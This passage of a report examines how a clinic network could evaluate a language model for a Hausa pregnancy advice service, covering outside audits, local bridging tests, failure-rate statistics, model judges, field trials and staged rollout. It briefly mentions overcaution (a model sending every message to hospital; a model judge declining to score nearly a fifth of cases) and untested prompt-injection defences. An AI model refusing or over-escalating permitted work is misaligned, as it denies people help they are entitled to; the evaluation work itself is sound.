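Published audits are scarce, though their exact number is uncertain. A Chilean university laboratory, GobLab, has published summaries of its assessments of more than a dozen public systems, and counting each one separately would bring the total above twenty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also say they found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, but *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) is an outside audit of YouTube search results in South Africa and the United States. Even thirty or forty published audits would be very few compared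 with the number of systems in use.

### Is the problem money, skill or access?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage stems from a lack of funding, because people acquire auditing skills when someone pays for audits. Their best evidence comes from their own work for Germany's development agency, GIZ, in which small teams with a funder and modest budgets assessed thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and found fixable problems in every one. In medicine, clinical trial registrations on the main American register tripled within two years after journal editors began requiring registration in 2005.

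They also have an interest in the answer. Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors. Some of their own evidence points to other causes. Amnesty International had money and expertise when it tried to audit a system that links people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, but it could not get access. Eticas completed two paid audits in Latin America that the public never saw. More money would not have solved either problem unless the funder had also insisted on access and publication.

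Skilled auditors are also scarce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey in which only 37% of self-identified practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. They say their own projects are inexpensive because they learned where to look from several hundred earlier ones, which suggests that a new team with the same budget would find less. They also point out that test sets for most African languages are few or missing, and a funder can't get them made in time for a launch next month.

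Funding is probably the best place to start, since a funder can make access and publication conditions of a grant while also paying people to learn. This suits the clinic network especially well because it owns its service and can let an auditor in. If a donor is paying for the service, the network could ask for the same grant to include an evaluation budget and an agreement, made before the results are known, to publish them.

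GIZ and Eticas have published their method, so a local team could follow it. One of the thirteen assessments covered a service that answers farmers' questions in Kenya and India by searching trusted documents. Its builders had checked the answers carefully, but had no organised defence against prompt injection and no plan for handling AI failures. A clinic that focused on the quality of its AI system's answers could easily have the same weaknesses.

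### When an outside report fills a gap

The network should first write down the question it can't answer. It should then imagine the assessor repeating the test today on the network's service, with messages from the network's patients. The network can use the report to answer its question if the test measures the relevant harm, the assessor was free to publish a bad result, and nobody at the network can name a plausible reason why the score would change much. If they can name one, such as a different language or a compressed model, the network still needs evidence about its effect.

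| The network's question | Closest outside evidence | Does it fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer described its risks honestly? | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Largely, for Anthropic and the risks METR examined |
| Will the hosted model resist attempts to get help with weapons? | Gray Swan's scores for the same version | Largely, if the clinics' account has the same safeguards |
| Will the model agree with a relative who plays down bleeding? | Gray Swan's sycophancy scores | No, until someone tests medical messages in Hausa |
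| Will an open-weight model refuse harmful requests in Hausa? | The joint exercise's Kiswahili results | No, because the language and probably the model differ |
| Does the 4-bit copy behave like the original? | None of these assessments | No |
| Are its answers about danger signs in pregnancy correct in Hausa? | None of these assessments | No |

A report that doesn't fill a gap may still be enough reason to reject a model. If a model did badly on a similar test, the network can easily choose another, even though a good result on that test would not have shown that the model was safe for the network's patients.

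## Running a small local test

None of the outside assessments covers danger signs of pregnancy in Hausa, so the network has to test that itself. Its Hausa-speaking nurses can help it run a bridging test, a small test of whether a larger result from elsewhere holds locally. Such a test can reveal common faults before they affect patients, but it is unlikely to reveal rare ones.

### The least a deployer can do

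The nurses start by choosing the two or three harms that matter most. They might choose replies that tell a woman with a danger sign to wait, and replies that recommend a medicine or dose that is unsafe in pregnancy. The third might be replies that refuse to help a woman with an ordinary complaint or send her to hospital unnecessarily. If the test left out this third harm, a model could pass by treating every message as an emergency.

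Next they write localised prompts. For the Korean test described earlier, Lee and colleagues report that adapting each task to local circumstances took 30 to 60 minutes. Each task included a harmful prompt, a harmless one and the scoring questions. Their reviewers checked that the references were Korean, that the translator had replaced the right details, that each replacement played the same role as the original, and that the text read naturally. Nurses who write in Hausa from the start should be quicker because they have nothing to translate.

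Health workers can supply many realistic questions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. If 21 of the network's nurses each wrote down ten messages like those they hear from patients, the network would have 210 prompts. It could use 150 for danger signs and 30 for each of the other harms. The nurses should keep the misspellings and English words, and leave out the details that patients leave out.

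The technician then uses an ordinary phone to send every prompt through the finished service several times, with the same instructions, filters and settings that patients will get. Options A and B need separate tests. If the network rewrites its instructions after a failure, it should test the new version with fresh prompts, because the old ones would only show that it had fixed the known cases.

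Two nurses score each answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settles disagreements. They use yes-or-no questions written beforehand for each prompt, such as whether the answer tells the woman to go to a clinic today. Running 210 prompts three times produces 630 answers. At two minutes an answer, scoring takes each of the first two nurses 21 hours.

The network must fix the pass mark before anyone sees an answer. Suppose a model passes if it fails on no more than one of the 150 danger-sign prompts. A model that would fail on 5% of such prompts has a 0.4% chance of passing. The chance is about 20% at a true failure rate of 2%, and 83% at 0.5%. If the network retests the model with new prompts each time it fails, a model with a 2% failure rate has a 48% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so the rules should also limit the number of attempts.

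### How much a clean result shows

If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

*Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule agrees with Kaur's figures, in which about 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and about 30,000 support a rate below 1 in 10,000. A network that wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6.

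A few failures raise the bound considerably:

| Independent prompts | Upper bound with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 24% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.026% |

The 30 prompts about medicines can therefore reliably detect only frequent errors. If all 30 answers are safe, the model might still give dangerous advice about medicines nearly one time in ten. The bounds also apply only to messages like the ones in the test. If the nurses didn't think to include a woman who describes her bleeding with a euphemism, safe answers to the other prompts don't show how the model would respond to her, however many prompts there are.

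### Why repeats don't count as new trials

Running 30 prompts ten times each probably gives less evidence than running 300 different prompts once. A model that understands a message on the first attempt will probably understand it on the second, and one that misreads a local word for "fits" may misread it every time. If the model always treated the same prompt the same way, the network would learn no more from ten runs than from one, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%, not the 1% it would get from 300 different prompts.

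Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the loss with a design effect, the factor by which related observations inflate the sample a study needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent ones. The network won't know the correlation in advance, so the simplest approach is to count prompts instead of runs and mark a prompt as failed if any of its answers is dangerous.

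Repeating each prompt is still worth the nurses' time because some failures are intermittent. If a model answers a prompt dangerously one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the failure and three runs have a 49% chance. Prompts written from one template overlap, so the network should collect messages from many nurses.

### Adding the developer's data

The developer may have tested far more prompts than the clinic network could. In an invented example, the developer saw 20 failures in 10,000 prompts and the network saw 3 in 150. The network could ignore the developer's data, pool it with its own, or count each of the developer's prompts as a fraction of a local one.

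The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any data arrive. That has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to the results. If *w* is the weight on each of the developer's prompts, the estimated failure rate is

(1 + 3 + 20w) / (2 + 150 + 10,000w).

| Weight on the developer's data | Local prompts it is worth | Estimated failure rate | 95% probability that the rate is below |
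|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The highest estimate is eleven times the lowest, although all three use the same test results. The weight reflects an untested assumption about how far the developer's result applies to the clinics. Giving that result full weight also produces the narrowest range, so the calculation looks most precise when the network has assumed the most. If the network accepts estimates of up to 1%, a weight of about 0.03 is enough for the model to pass.

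The local results provide some evidence about how much weight to give the developer's rate of 0.2%. If that rate applied at the clinics, the chance of three or more failures in 150 prompts would be about 1 in 280. The network should therefore not give it full weight, and should look for the cause of the difference, which might be the language, the compressed copy or stricter scoring. A local test with no failures would be consistent with a rate of 0.2%, but it wouldn't justify full weight either, because a model with a rate of 1% would have a 22% chance of the same result.

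A network that cannot justify any particular weight should make its decision with the weight at zero, then check whether a modest weight would change it. If it would, the decision depends on the assumed weight, and the network needs better evidence for it, perhaps from running the developer's published English prompts through its own service.

### Can a model do the scoring?

Scoring takes more of the nurses' time than anything else in the test, so the network may want a model judge to do it. Researchers usually check such a judge by measuring its agreement with people. Raw agreement can mislead, because if 95% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

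κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two human annotators in Lee and colleagues' study agreed on 94.0% of verdicts, where chance would have given about 52%, so their kappa was 0.87.

The team compared model judges with these annotators on 1,489 yes-or-no questions about what the responses contained, covering 97 tasks in up to four versions each. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best judges in English, had a kappa of 0.80 on the original English versions, 0.65 on the Korean translations and 0.69 on the fully localised Korean versions. Thirteen of the 14 judges agreed less with people on the translations than on the English originals. The exception was a Korean model, Kanana 2, which scored 0.67 on both.

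Each figure comes from fewer than a hundred tasks, so small differences between judges mean little. The Korean responses may also have been harder for anyone to score, and the human kappa of 0.87 can't rule this out because it covers all the versions together. But the drop in nearly every judge's accuracy is hard to dismiss, and it could be larger in Hausa. Using several judges didn't solve the problem. The panel of three that best matched people in English had an accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 in English and 0.75 in localised Korean. Opus also declined to score nearly a fifth of the cases, and an assessor who left those out might lose some of the most dangerous answers.

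Evidence from health care in Africa is no more encouraging. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how five model judges and six clinicians rated answers to Rwandan health workers' questions. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much too lenient and GPT-5 much too harsh. In Kinyarwanda, four of the judges gave ratings further from the clinicians', though the change for Gemini could be due to chance. GPT-OSS's ratings were closer.

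The clinicians often disagreed with each other too. The average kappa was 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a clinician and a model. It was higher between two models, at 0.53, but agreement among several model judges is poor evidence that they are right, because they may share the same mistakes. For example, three of them preferred longer answers much more strongly than the clinicians did.

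The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. Williams and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as understanding of local context. OpenAI reported much better agreement on HealthBench, where doctors wrote specific yes-or-no criteria for each conversation. This is another reason for the nurses to write their own questions for each prompt, whoever does the scoring.

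In other languages with little digital text, judges can miss what a native speaker notices at once. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested judges on Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The judges' ratings matched native speakers' moderately well on grammar, but not on whether the text was proper Bashkir. On that question, the judges ranked GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a modern one that native speakers preferred. A survey, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), includes a study in which a judge agreed very little with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. But the government institutes' joint exercise found close agreement in Kiswahili, so the network can't assume that every judge will fail in Hausa.

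Model judges are much cheaper than people. In the Rwandan study, people cost $9.17 per answer and the most expensive model judge about $0.12. At those rates, scoring the network's 630 answers would cost about $5,800 with people and $77 with the model, though nurses already on its staff may cost less. The test is still small enough for the network to pay people to score every answer. Comparing their scores with a model judge's would show how well the judge performs in Hausa. If it performs well, the network might later use it to choose which of thousands of live replies a nurse should read first. To trust the judge with more than that, the network would have to know how many dangerous replies it misses. A judge that caught all of 30 known examples might still miss up to about 10% of dangerous replies.

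### What happened in field trials

Patients may not do what nurses expect, and staff may use a model's advice badly. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied this in Kano, in northern Nigeria, without exposing patients to the model's mistakes. At two clinics, 21 community health workers saw patients on 660 visits, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after reading a model's comments. A doctor then examined and treated every patient independently, and nobody used the model's advice for treatment.

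The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors, who compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which, saw little or no improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the share hardly changed after the model's comments. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

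Three academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients rated the revised plans much more favourably. They may have known more about long-term risks than the doctors at the clinics, but they had not met the patients. The clinic network will face the same problem when its nurses score replies on a screen, because a reply can read well and still be wrong for the woman who receives it.

Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in Kenya, has tested a similar tool, AI Consult, in live care. It reads a clinician's notes and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from an early version. They found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and in 67 of those the clinician had adopted at least part of it. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.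 According to Devex, a later study of nearly 40,000 visits by Penda and OpenAI found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

The randomised trial came next, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Clinical officers are not doctors but have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned them after three and 14 days to find out whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

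| Outcome | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it. The plausible range, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Doctors rated the notes and treatment plans as better with the tool, but the trial did not show that patients recovered more often.

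Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. By the rule of three, zero in 4,693 patients is still consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. Patients of the same officer are not fully independent, and the trial's planners assumed a design effect of 1.5, which would raise the limit to roughly 1 in 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract but warn in the discussion that the trial could not detect rare severe harms. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events.

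The result is only indirect evidence for a pregnancy line. The model advised trained officers rather than patients, and the trial excluded routine antenatal visits and anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment. When doctors reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most urgent alerts, they judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An officer at Penda could ignore those alerts, but a woman at home would have nobody to tell her to ignore bad advice.

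The trial also needed far more help than a small deployer can expect. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. Researchers from Kenya and Britain ran the study, six family doctors judged the outcomes, and an independent board monitored safety. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Running the model itself cost only about $0.04 per patient.

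A later randomised trial, in Sierra Leone, needed similar support. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. From October to December 2025, half the classes used Gemini in some of their lessons. Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already strong gained more, so the tool may have widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

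Each school had a full-time monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical faults, and outside firms wrote the tests and collected the data. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the trial, so the result comes from a mixture of the two models. A school that adopted the software without the monitors, training or devices would be running a different programme.

### Launching in stages

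The network can't run a trial on that scale, but it can increase the model's responsibility gradually. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study in Rwanda that will record and transcribe consultations so that a model can analyse them before anyone relies on its advice. The clinics could do much the same with text messages if nurses answered the first ones themselves.

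| Stage | Who answers the woman | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | A nurse, while the model writes drafts that nobody sends | The drafts meet the pass mark on real messages |
| Approved | A nurse, who checks each draft and sends or rewrites it | Nurses rarely find a dangerous draft and can keep up |
| Supervised | The model, while a nurse on duty reads every reply within minutes | Nurses find no dangerous replies, and call-backs reveal no harm |
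| Sampled | The model, while nurses read flagged replies and a random sample | The network keeps checking for as long as the service runs |

The silent stage also gives the network real messages, which it can add to its test set once it has the women's consent and has removed names.

The test will be slow because most messages are routine. If a pilot in one district brings in 40 messages a day and 5% of them mention a danger sign, the network will receive two such messages a day. It would need 150 days to collect the 300 that could support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The network could reach 300 sooner by adding districts, but it would then need more nurses to check the drafts.

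Reading replies won't reveal what happened to the women, so someone has to phone a sample of them. The Penda trial lost touch with only about 1% of its patients, partly because research assistants called every day until someone answered. The women hardest to reach may include those who came to harm, so the network should report how many it could not reach and not count them as unharmed.

### When to stop

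The independent board in the Penda trial reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the study. The clinic network could ask a doctor from another organisation to play this part. It should write its stop rules before the launch and give every nurse on duty the power to switch off the model, which would leave the fixed Hausa message and the nurses' phone number in place. The rules might be:

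- **Dangerous drafts.** While nurses still approve replies, stop the pilot if three of the first 100 drafts to women with danger signs are dangerous.
- **A dangerous reply that reaches a woman.** Phone her at once, switch off automatic replies the same day, and go back to approving each one until the network understands the cause.
- **A death or serious injury.** Switch off the model if a woman dies or comes to serious harm after using the service, until the outside doctor has reviewed the case.
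- **Too few nurses.** Stop accepting new users if the nurses can't read replies within the promised time.
- **A changed system.** Return to the silent stage and repeat the local test if the model version, instructions, filters or precision change.

The first rule's threshold is a compromise. A service with a true failure rate of 1% would have an 8% chance of stopping unnecessarily, while one with a rate of 5% would have an 88% chance of stopping. The network can tolerate a few failures at that stage because a nurse should catch them. Once the model answers women directly, one dangerous reply is enough reason to pause.

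### Harms too rare for a pilot

Suppose 2,000 women use the service during the pilot and the network finds no serious harm. The upper bound on the rate of serious harm is then 0.15%, so if 50,000 women used the service in a year, up to 75 cases would be consistent with the pilot. This bound assumes the network would have noticed every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

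No pilot the network could afford would rule out deaths from false reassurance at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Nor would it rule out a rare reaction between two medicines, or violence against a woman after a relative reads a reply on a shared phone. Some pregnant women will die whether or not they use the service, so if one died during the pilot, the network might not be able to tell whether the model contributed. A pilot run only in the dry season also can't show what happens when the roads flood.

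The network can make some of these harms less likely even if it can't measure them. It could end every reply with the same short list of danger signs, written by the nurses, and a number to call. It could also stop the model from recommending medicines and pass those questions to a nurse, which would remove a harm that 30 test prompts could barely measure.

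## What assurance that travels must contain

The network would spend weeks on its local test, partly because it has to guess at things the developer already knows. The nurses don't know which kinds of message the model had trouble with in the developer's tests, and the technician doesn't know which later changes would invalidate the nurses' result. A developer could provide portable assurance, meaning safety evidence written so that a deployer can tell whether it applies to their own use of the model. Suppliers in several older industries have done something similar for decades.

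### Relying on a supplier's evidence

A company that makes railway signalling equipment sells the same product to many railways, and none of those railways wants to repeat the company's safety analysis. In Europe the company follows the standard EN 50129, whose current edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), separates generic products, generic applications and specific applications. A sensor that counts train wheels is a generic product, a reusable design for level crossings that includes the sensor is a generic application, and the crossing on one particular road is a specific application. The standard is meant to let national railways accept each other's approvals of the sensor and the reusable design, but not of the individual crossing. The Irish railway regulator, CRR, follows the same principle in its template for applicants. A project can draw on the sensor's safety case, but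 only a case for the specific application can support acceptance.

EN 50129 also has a template for conditions of use, which it calls "safety-related application conditions". The sensor's maker might require the railway to mount the sensor a certain distance from power cables and inspect it every six months. Whoever builds the crossing has to show that it meets each condition, or pass the condition on to whoever will run the crossing, so that none is overlooked when one company hands over to another.

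The railway can rely on the maker because an engineer can check such conditions with a tape measure and a calendar, and because the crossing still needs its own safety case. Conditions for a language model are harder to write because nobody knows all the features of a message that affect the model's answer. Unlike the railway, a clinic can often launch a chatbot without showing anyone a safety case.

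Makers of car parts are in a position closer to an AI developer's, because they often design a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". For example, a chipmaker might assume that the car will switch to a safe state within a tenth of a second if the chip reports a fault. It designs and tests the chip on that assumption, then tells the carmaker about it. If the real car takes longer, the carmaker has to change the car, get the chip changed or show that the delay is harmless.

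A chip maker doesn't have to foresee every car its chip will go into, as long as it states its assumptions. But a chip has a narrow job and a fixed set of connections, so engineers can list most of what it depends on. A language model accepts any text, so its developer could leave out the most important assumption without noticing.

Companies that rent out software or computing often give customers an auditor's report called a SOC 2 report. In the fuller version, the auditor tests the supplier's controls over a stated period, typically several months, and lists any failures. The report also lists "complementary user entity controls", the things the supplier assumes each customer does. A payroll service might promise that only authorised people can see salaries if the customer reports when an employee leaves. A customer can rely on the report because an outsider did the testing and the customer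 can check that it is doing the things on its own list.

Many AI companies also have SOC 2 reports, but these cover matters such as security and confidentiality. A hosted model could keep patients' messages confidential and still give dangerous advice, such as telling a bleeding woman to wait.

Medicines regulators have an arrangement closer to what the clinics need. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), a guideline for the European Union, Japan and the United States, explains when a regulator can approve a medicine based on trials done abroad. The regulator first asks whether the evidence as a whole meets its own standards, and then whether the foreign results apply to the local population. If it is unclear whether they apply, the company tests this with a limited local study, called a bridging study. One successful bridging study should usually be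 enough.

ICH lists properties that make a medicine more likely to act differently in different populations, such as a steep response to small changes in dose or a high likelihood of inappropriate use. It also lists language, education and medical practice as local factors that matter. If a medicine has few of those properties and the two regions practise medicine in similar ways, the company may not need a bridging study.

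The guideline also sets out what should follow from each result:

- If the medicine works as well and as safely as it did abroad, the foreign results apply.
- If it does so only at a different dose, they can often still apply with the dose adjusted.
- If the study is too small to confirm the side effects, the company may have to collect more safety data. ICH puts the number needed to assess serious events in the 1% range at about 300 patients.
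- If the study fails to confirm that the medicine is safe and effective, the company needs further clinical data, such as full trials.

A medicine contains the same molecule in Tokyo and Chicago, but a developer may replace a hosted model during a local test. Pharmacologists can also explain why a medicine might act differently in another population, for instance because a single enzyme breaks it down and people inherit different forms of that enzyme. Nobody has a comparable list of reasons why a language model might behave differently in another setting, although small model size, compression and use in a low-resource language would be reasonable first entries.

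A bigger difference is that a bridging study extends a complete body of evidence that a regulator has already examined, while the clinic network has only a system card. If the developer never tested advice about danger signs in pregnancy in any language, the network's Hausa test has no earlier results to extend, and the network has to judge the model on that test alone.

### Keeping part of a safety case

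If the network has a safety case for its service and the developer releases a new version of the model, starting the case again would be expensive. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York address a similar problem in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023). Engineers may retrain part of a self-driving car after its release, and under current practice the retrained part needs a whole new safety case. With transfer assurance, they would keep the parts of the old safety case that the change did not affect and redo the rest.

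The engineers first go through the safety case and build a monitor for each assumption that could stop being true. For example, if a speech recogniser learned from adult voices, a monitor should flag a child's voice. Another safety case might cover a component that classifies objects correctly 87% of the time and assume that it encounters a risky object once every ten hours of operation. The component would then misclassify a risky object about once every 77 hours. If risky objects became twice as common, these mistakes would too, even if the component stayed the same. A monitor therefore counts the risky objects.

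When a monitor gives a warning, people decide which parts of the safety case are in doubt. They may be able to restrict where the system operates instead of retraining it. If they retrain it, they repeat only the affected steps and then update the monitors. The clinic network could build simple monitors too, such as a weekly count of messages that mention danger signs or are in a language other than Hausa or English.

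But York's process is for a team that built the component and wrote its safety case, and the network has done neither. Picardi and colleagues also say they do not yet have a strategy for partial assurance of models trained in increments. There is also no guidance on when to collect more data and when to restrict use instead. Transfer assurance is a sensible way to organise a safety case, but nobody can yet promise that it will save the network any work.

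*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) argues that a test procedure can carry over to a new deployment, but not its numerical results. The evidence comes from a game in which three AI agents with unequal resources must together contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule decides which agents drop out. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models and five rules, changing only the rule or the model.

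Removing the richest agent was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents on average under it. The same rule was the most dangerous for four of the other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%. Someone who approved the rule after testing Gemini and then used it with Claude would have picked the worst of the five. Removing the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 starting positions. A finding about what to avoid may therefore apply to other models even when a finding about what is safest does not.

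Chen also tested a fix on GPT-5.1. Under the rule that removes the poorest agent, that agent dropped out in 81% of one-round games. When Chen deleted the sentence that named the poorest agent as the loser, the figure fell to 22%. In three-round games the same change lowered it only from 87% to 65%, because the agents often worked out the hidden rule from which agents were already out. A clinic that tests a fix on single messages could similarly overestimate its effect.

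The game is very different from a pregnancy advice line, and Chen does not suggest using its percentages elsewhere. Rerunning the whole procedure would also require evaluation capacity that a small deployer lacks. ICH's approach is less demanding because the foreign numbers can be used after a limited local study supports them. A developer could draw on all three by stating which results depend on which assumptions and supplying a local test that a clinic can run.

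### What a developer would have to supply

Portable assurance for a language model would need at least nine items. Developers already publish some of them in part.

| Item | What it would contain | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact configuration | The model version, instructions, filters, tools, settings and precision behind each result | Partly. System cards name the model, but customers often cannot match the name to the version they receive |
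| Hazards covered | Each harm tested, what counted as a failure, and known harms left out | Mostly, though the omissions are harder to find |
| Results by language and user group | The number of prompts and failures for each group | Rarely by language, and almost never by type of user |
| Assumptions | Who the users are, who checks the answers and which protections are running | In a few published safety cases, with gaps |
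| Conditions of use | What the deployer must do or avoid, with a way to check each one | Partly. Usage policies exist, but few conditions come with a check |
| Bridging test | Instructions for writing prompts, a scoring guide, a pass mark and the developer's own results | No. Public test sets are the nearest thing |
| Notice of changes | A warning before each change, with a list of the results it affects | Partly. Developers announce new versions, but not which of a customer's evidence is out of date |
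| Events that void the case | Changes and discoveries after which nobody should rely on it | Almost never |
| Incident channel | A contact for dangerous answers, a deadline for replying, and warnings to other deployers | Partly. Feedback forms exist, usually without the other two |

The results should list groups that the developer did not test, with a zero in the column for prompts. A line reading "Hausa: 0 prompts" would save the network from searching a hundred pages. The column also keeps readers from confusing no failures in 20 prompts with no failures in 3,000.

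Results in many languages would also provide something like ICH's measure of sensitivity. If the unsafe rate stays between 0.2% and 0.3% across 30 unrelated languages, a clinic working in another language has some reason to expect a similar rate. If it ranges from 0.2% to 4%, the clinic has little basis for predicting its own rate. Even a narrow range is weaker evidence than it looks, because the languages a developer leaves out are probably those with the least training text.

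Developers could make many conditions of use much easier to check. For example, they could replace "ensure appropriate human oversight", which could mean many things, with "a clinician who reads the user's language sees every urgent message within ten minutes, at any hour". The network can check whether it meets that condition, and under its present plan it does not.

For the bridging test, the developer should supply a recipe and some scored examples. The recipe might be to collect 150 messages that mention a danger sign, written by people who hear from such patients. The scored examples would help the nurses agree on what counts as dangerous. The developer should also include a few answers it knows are bad, which the network can mix in with the real ones to see whether its nurses catch them. The developer should publish its own results from the same recipe in English and other languages,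 so that the network can compare its score with them.

ICH's four outcomes suggest how the network can use the result. If the Hausa score matches the developer's, the network can give more weight to the developer's larger body of results on the same hazard. If it matches only after the service starts asking set questions, the network can keep the questions and retest with fresh messages. A good score on a small test does not rule out rare harms. If the model fails the test, the developer's health results do not apply to the clinics, however many prompts the developer used.

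Both parties need to contribute to the list of voiding events, because the developer would be the first to know about a fault in its own test and the network the first to know that women had begun to send voice messages. Chen's safety-case template calls for a new certificate after any change to the model, its instructions, the software that coordinates the agents or the rule under test. The developer could also follow York's idea and link each event to the results it affects. For instance, a change to the filters would put the refusal rates in doubt, but not a finding that the model knows little biology.

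An incident channel would alert deployers to failures that others have found. If a nurse in Kano found that a model misread a local word for convulsions, every other Hausa service using the same model would need to know that day. At present she could tell the developer, but might have no way to reach the other services.

### One page for the clinics

The network can use this format without waiting for developers to adopt it. It can fill in a page from what it already knows and write "unknown" where it has no answer.

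| Item | Option A: hosted model | Option B: 4-bit copy in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Dated model name, the developer's default filters, the network's first set of instructions, one call per message | The file's checksum, who compressed it and how, the same instructions, no filters yet |
| Hazards covered | Weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful requests, health answers. Not missed danger signs in Hausa | Much the same, but for the original model. Not missed danger signs in Hausa |
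| Results for these users | Hausa: unknown. Pregnant women: unknown | The same, and nothing for this copy |
| Assumptions | The tested filters are on (to confirm). The developer can spot and ban misusers (only partly true, because it sees one customer) | The deployer adds its own safeguards (not yet true) |
| Conditions of use | Whether the contract allows medical answers that no clinician has checked: unknown | The licence allows the use, and the network bears the risk |
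| Bridging test | 150 danger-sign messages, at most one failure. Not yet run | The same, plus a comparison with the uncompressed model. Not yet run |
| Notice of changes | None promised. The software records the model name with each answer | Nothing changes unless the technician changes it. Check monthly for warnings about the model |
| Events that void this page | A new version, filter or set of instructions, the start of voice messages, or a dangerous reply | The same, plus a new copy, new software or a new computer |
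| Incident channel | The developer's support address. Reply time unknown | The public pages of the developer and of whoever made the copy. Nobody has promised to reply |

Each entry should include a date and the name of the person who checked it. The page has no total score, because a good entry in one row cannot make up for a missing one in another. For example, nobody can tell from a precise configuration entry whether the model understands Hausa.

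Under both options, the most important gaps are the Hausa results and the bridging test. The network can run the bridging test itself, but it would have no developer's score to compare with its own.

### Cost, leaks and secrets

Developers may object to the cost. Project DISCO, a technology-industry commentary site, criticized New York's RAISE Act, arguing that a perpetual requirement for independent audits would add rigid costs without demonstrably improving safety. But it also said that developers should have to share enough information for downstream companies to meet their own obligations. Most of the nine items are this kind of information. A developer that has run a test already knows which version it used and how many prompts were in each language.

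New tests in many languages would be expensive, though much less so if deployers shared them. Suppose that writing and checking a Hausa test takes 200 hours and that scoring one service's answers takes 42, as it would for the network's two nurses. Fifty Hausa services would spend 12,100 hours in total if each made its own test, but 2,300 if they shared one.

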